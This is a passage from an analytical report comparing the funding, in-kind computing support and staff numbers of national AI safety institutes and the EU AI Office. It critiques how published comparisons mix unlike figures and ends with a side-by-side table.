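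Counting relabelled money as new funding inflates the totals. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the EU AI Office's initial €46.5 million came from existing budgets, and Singapore's grant dates from 2022. By the autumn of 2024, five governments or blocs had announced about $264 million at the exchange rates of the time, a third of it from the EU and Singapore.

Britain's £100 million also predates the Bletchley summit, by about six months, but excluding it as well would be too strict because the British government set up the institute and the summit as parts of the same policy. Without the British money, the total would fall to $46 million, from Canada and the United States.

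### Help in kind

The British institute's website lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing, 25 times its £60 million annual budget. The £1.5 billion is the value of a national programme the institute shares with many other users. In June 2025 the government pledged up to £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh and said scientists at all UK universities would have access to it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

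The value of the institute's share depends on how much computing it uses, and IFP's budget for a larger American institute offers a rough guide. IFP sets computing at 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs, which is about $5.7 million (£4.2 million) a year in its $84 million version of the institute. If the British institute used the same amount, the in-kind support would be worth about 7 per cent of its budget and less than a third of 1 per cent of the £1.5 billion.

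The British institute may use much more than that, since it does alignment research as well as testing. At five times IFP's level, the computing would be worth £21 million a year, about a third of its cash budget. Priority access is also valuable when a model is due for release within days and other users are waiting for the same machines.

Gifts from companies are even harder to value. HM Treasury lists up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for the AI Biosecurity Lab, while the government is putting in £100 million. Honouring the credits costs the companies less than the list price, and the lab may not use them all. The safety institute's early access to unreleased models has no list price, although its tests would be much less useful without that access.

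### Regulators and testing bodies

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together and compares them with similar bodies in the EU, Canada, France and Singapore. This grouping also makes sense for budgets, although Japan's institute depends much more on contractors than the other two.

The EU AI Office fits this comparison least well. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, describes the office's testing work as additional to its main job as a regulator. The Centre for Future Generations argues that the office is not an AI safety institute. In 2024 the Centre pointed out that the office still had no head for its safety unit more than 104 days after its launch, whereas the American institute had hired its head of AI safety within 74 days.

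The EU AI Office has 145 staff, more than the British technical team, but its AI safety team has 38. At Commission staff rates, 38 people cost between €3.8 million and €7.1 million a year. The safety team is the part of the office that resembles an institute, and on staff costs alone it is probably smaller than the American institute, even though the €46.5 million makes the EU look much better funded. The EU team can also draw on contracts with outside experts and on legal powers that no American tester has.

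### Counting people

The British institute's figure of more than 100 covers only technical staff, but the New York Times story gives "roughly 100 employees", as though that were the whole staff. IFP assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, a ratio it says is in line with the British institute's. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would need 10 to 17 support staff, plus any policy staff. Japan's prime minister described her target of 200 as on a par with Britain, so the British total is probably between 110 and 200.

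The British institute has about eight times the American budget but, on Transformer's estimate, only a little over three times the staff. With 100 people, Britain would spend about $800,000 per person, compared with about $330,000 in the United States. Grants, contracts and computing could explain some of the difference. But if Britain has closer to 200 staff, it spends about $400,000 per person, and most of the difference disappears.

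The choice of which teams to count can change a headcount even more. In February 2024 a British minister, Saqib Bhatti, told Parliament that the AI Policy Directorate and the AI Safety Institute together had roughly 200 officials. His answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers teams for regulation, strategy, international work and British AI capability. Someone who mistook the 200 for the institute's own staff would conclude that the institute had halved by 2026, although its technical team had roughly tripled.

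The figure of around 120 people that Sarah Munby gave the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee dates from only ten weeks earlier. If both figures covered the same people, the teams would have grown by two-thirds in that time. Munby and Bhatti more likely counted different groups of staff.

Secondees and shared staff affect headcounts most in small institutes. Japan's headcount of 31 is about 55 per cent higher than its number of full-time staff. Adding or removing ten secondees would change Britain's count of technical staff by about 10 per cent at most.

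### Where published comparisons mix unlike figures

The Centre for Future Generations published one of the earliest comparisons in a 2024 brief, and other groups reused its numbers. Its funding column lists a British sum "secured until 2030", a one-year American budget, and set-up money for the EU and Singapore, and marks Japan and France as unclear. The brief's key findings combine two separate British promises into £100 million secured until 2030, although the text further down lists them separately.

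The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, took the totals in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) from that work. It concluded that the United States had announced the least funding of the governments it compared, but acknowledged that the American figure would be "middling at best" if annualised and that the figures were not directly comparable. Its yearly figure for the EU assumes that the €46.5 million covers five years.

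| Body | Total announced by autumn 2024 | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $130 million | $65 million |
| European Union | $51 million | $10 million over five years, $51 million over one |
| Singapore | $37 million | $7 million over five years |
| Canada | $36 million | $7 million |
| United States | $10 million | $10 million |

The United States has the smallest total budget. Its annual budget ties with the EU's for second place if the five-year assumption is right, and ranks third if the EU's money was for one year. The Center's larger point still holds after this correction, since Britain had more than six times the American budget in either case. The Center also compared safety funding with private investment in AI, and the United States looks much worse by that measure because most of the leading developers are American.

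CSIS was more careful, warning that Britain was an outlier and that Canada's budget covered an unspecified period. Its statement that annual budgets "hover around $10 million" is still based on few countries. Of the network's ten members, Kenya and Australia had no institute, and the Centre for Future Generations had found no clear figure for Japan or France. CSIS also noted that the network's average would rise if the $47.7 million American request were approved, although only part of that money was for the institute.

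Some comparisons adjust for a country's size. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its institute the same share of the government budget as Britain does. But British public spending is about £1.3 trillion a year and American federal spending about $7 trillion, and scaling Britain's £66 million by those totals gives about $350 million. Scaling by the size of the two economies gives about $650 million. IFP probably used a narrower British total, such as departmental budgets without pensions and welfare.

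None of these figures is a good estimate of what an American institute needs. Testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one, so a country with eight times the economy does not need eight times as many testers. IFP's estimate is more useful because it costed specific tasks, putting the total at $26 million a year for a limited institute and $84 million for a well-equipped one. The second figure is close to the British £60 million, but the two are not independent, because IFP checked its staffing estimates against the British institute.

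In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists suggests $67 million to $155 million a year for an enlarged American institute, plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up. The set-up cost includes secure computing facilities, which the British institute gets partly through a national programme. It is a one-time sum, so adding it to the yearly figure would make comparisons with other annual budgets misleading.

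### Was Britain investing more than any other nation?

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told the Commons committee on 13 December 2023 that Britain was "investing more than any other nation in AI safety". This was almost certainly true of AI safety institutes at the time, since the American institute was six weeks old and had no appropriation, and Japan's did not yet exist.

The claim also holds against later budgets. CSIS put the British budget at about £50 million, or $65 million, a year in 2024. Not all of that money was for safety, but spending 16 per cent of it on safety would have been enough to exceed the American $10 million. The EU's €46.5 million is the one possible exception. If all of it was for a single year, Britain would have needed to spend nearly 80 per cent of its budget on safety to stay ahead.

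"AI safety" covers more than institutes, and there is too little evidence to compare countries' total spending on it. Governments also fund safety research through universities, defence agencies and science councils, and Donelan gave no figures for other countries. The published comparisons leave out China, which the New York Times lists among the countries with a similar institute. Her word "investing" also goes further than the evidence, because no published account shows how much of the first £100 million the government had spent.

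Relative to population, Singapore's funding may be higher than Britain's. If its S$50 million grant covers five years, it comes to about US$1.25 a year per resident, compared with about US$0.95 in Britain. But the grant was for digital trust in general, so the comparison overstates Singapore's spending on AI safety.

Britain still leads in 2026, but Japan has narrowed the gap in funding. Japan's supplementary ¥8.8 billion is worth roughly $55 million to $60 million at ¥150 to ¥160 to the dollar, about 70 per cent of the British budget for 2026–27. But it is a one-off, and some of it will go to other organisations.

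### The institutes side by side

Confidence in the table is "high" where a government document gives a figure for the institute itself, "medium" where the figure includes something else or is only a minimum, and "low" where the figure is an estimate or there is no separate figure. Dollar equivalents are approximate, and the Australian one assumes 65 to 70 US cents to the Australian dollar.

| Institute | Promise | Yearly equivalent | Latest money provided | Latest headcount | Confidence |
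|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £240m over four years from 2026–27; £120m more, no period given | £60m ($81m) before the extra money | £60m budget, 2026–27 | 100+ technical staff | Money high; staff medium |
| United States | No multi-year promise; $27m requested for 2027 | $27m | Up to $10m, fiscal year 2026; stopgap at about the same rate | About 30 | Money high; staff low |
| Canada | C$50m over five years from 2024–25 | C$10m ($7m) | C$2.4m in CIFAR awards, 2025; no figure for the whole institute | No separate figure | Promise high; delivery low |
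| Australia | A$29.8m over four years, then A$7.9m a year | A$7.45m ($5m) | A$10.5m budget, 2026–27 | No separate figure | Money high; staff low |
| Japan | 200 staff, no date | n/a | ¥8.8bn supplementary budget, 2025–26, partly for other bodies | 31, some shared with other employers | Medium |
| South Korea | An institute | n/a | No separate figure | No separate figure | Low |
| Singapore | An institute, using a S$50m grant from 2022 | S$10m ($8m) if over five years | No separate figure | No separate figure | Low |
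| India | ₹20.46 crore over five years for the safety pillar | ₹4.1 crore ($0.5m) | No separate figure | No separate figure | Promise medium; delivery low |
| France | An institute | n/a | No separate figure | No separate figure | Low |
| EU AI Office | 140 staff; 38 more proposed | n/a | €46.5m at the start, no period given | 145, of whom 38 are in the safety team | Staff high; money low |
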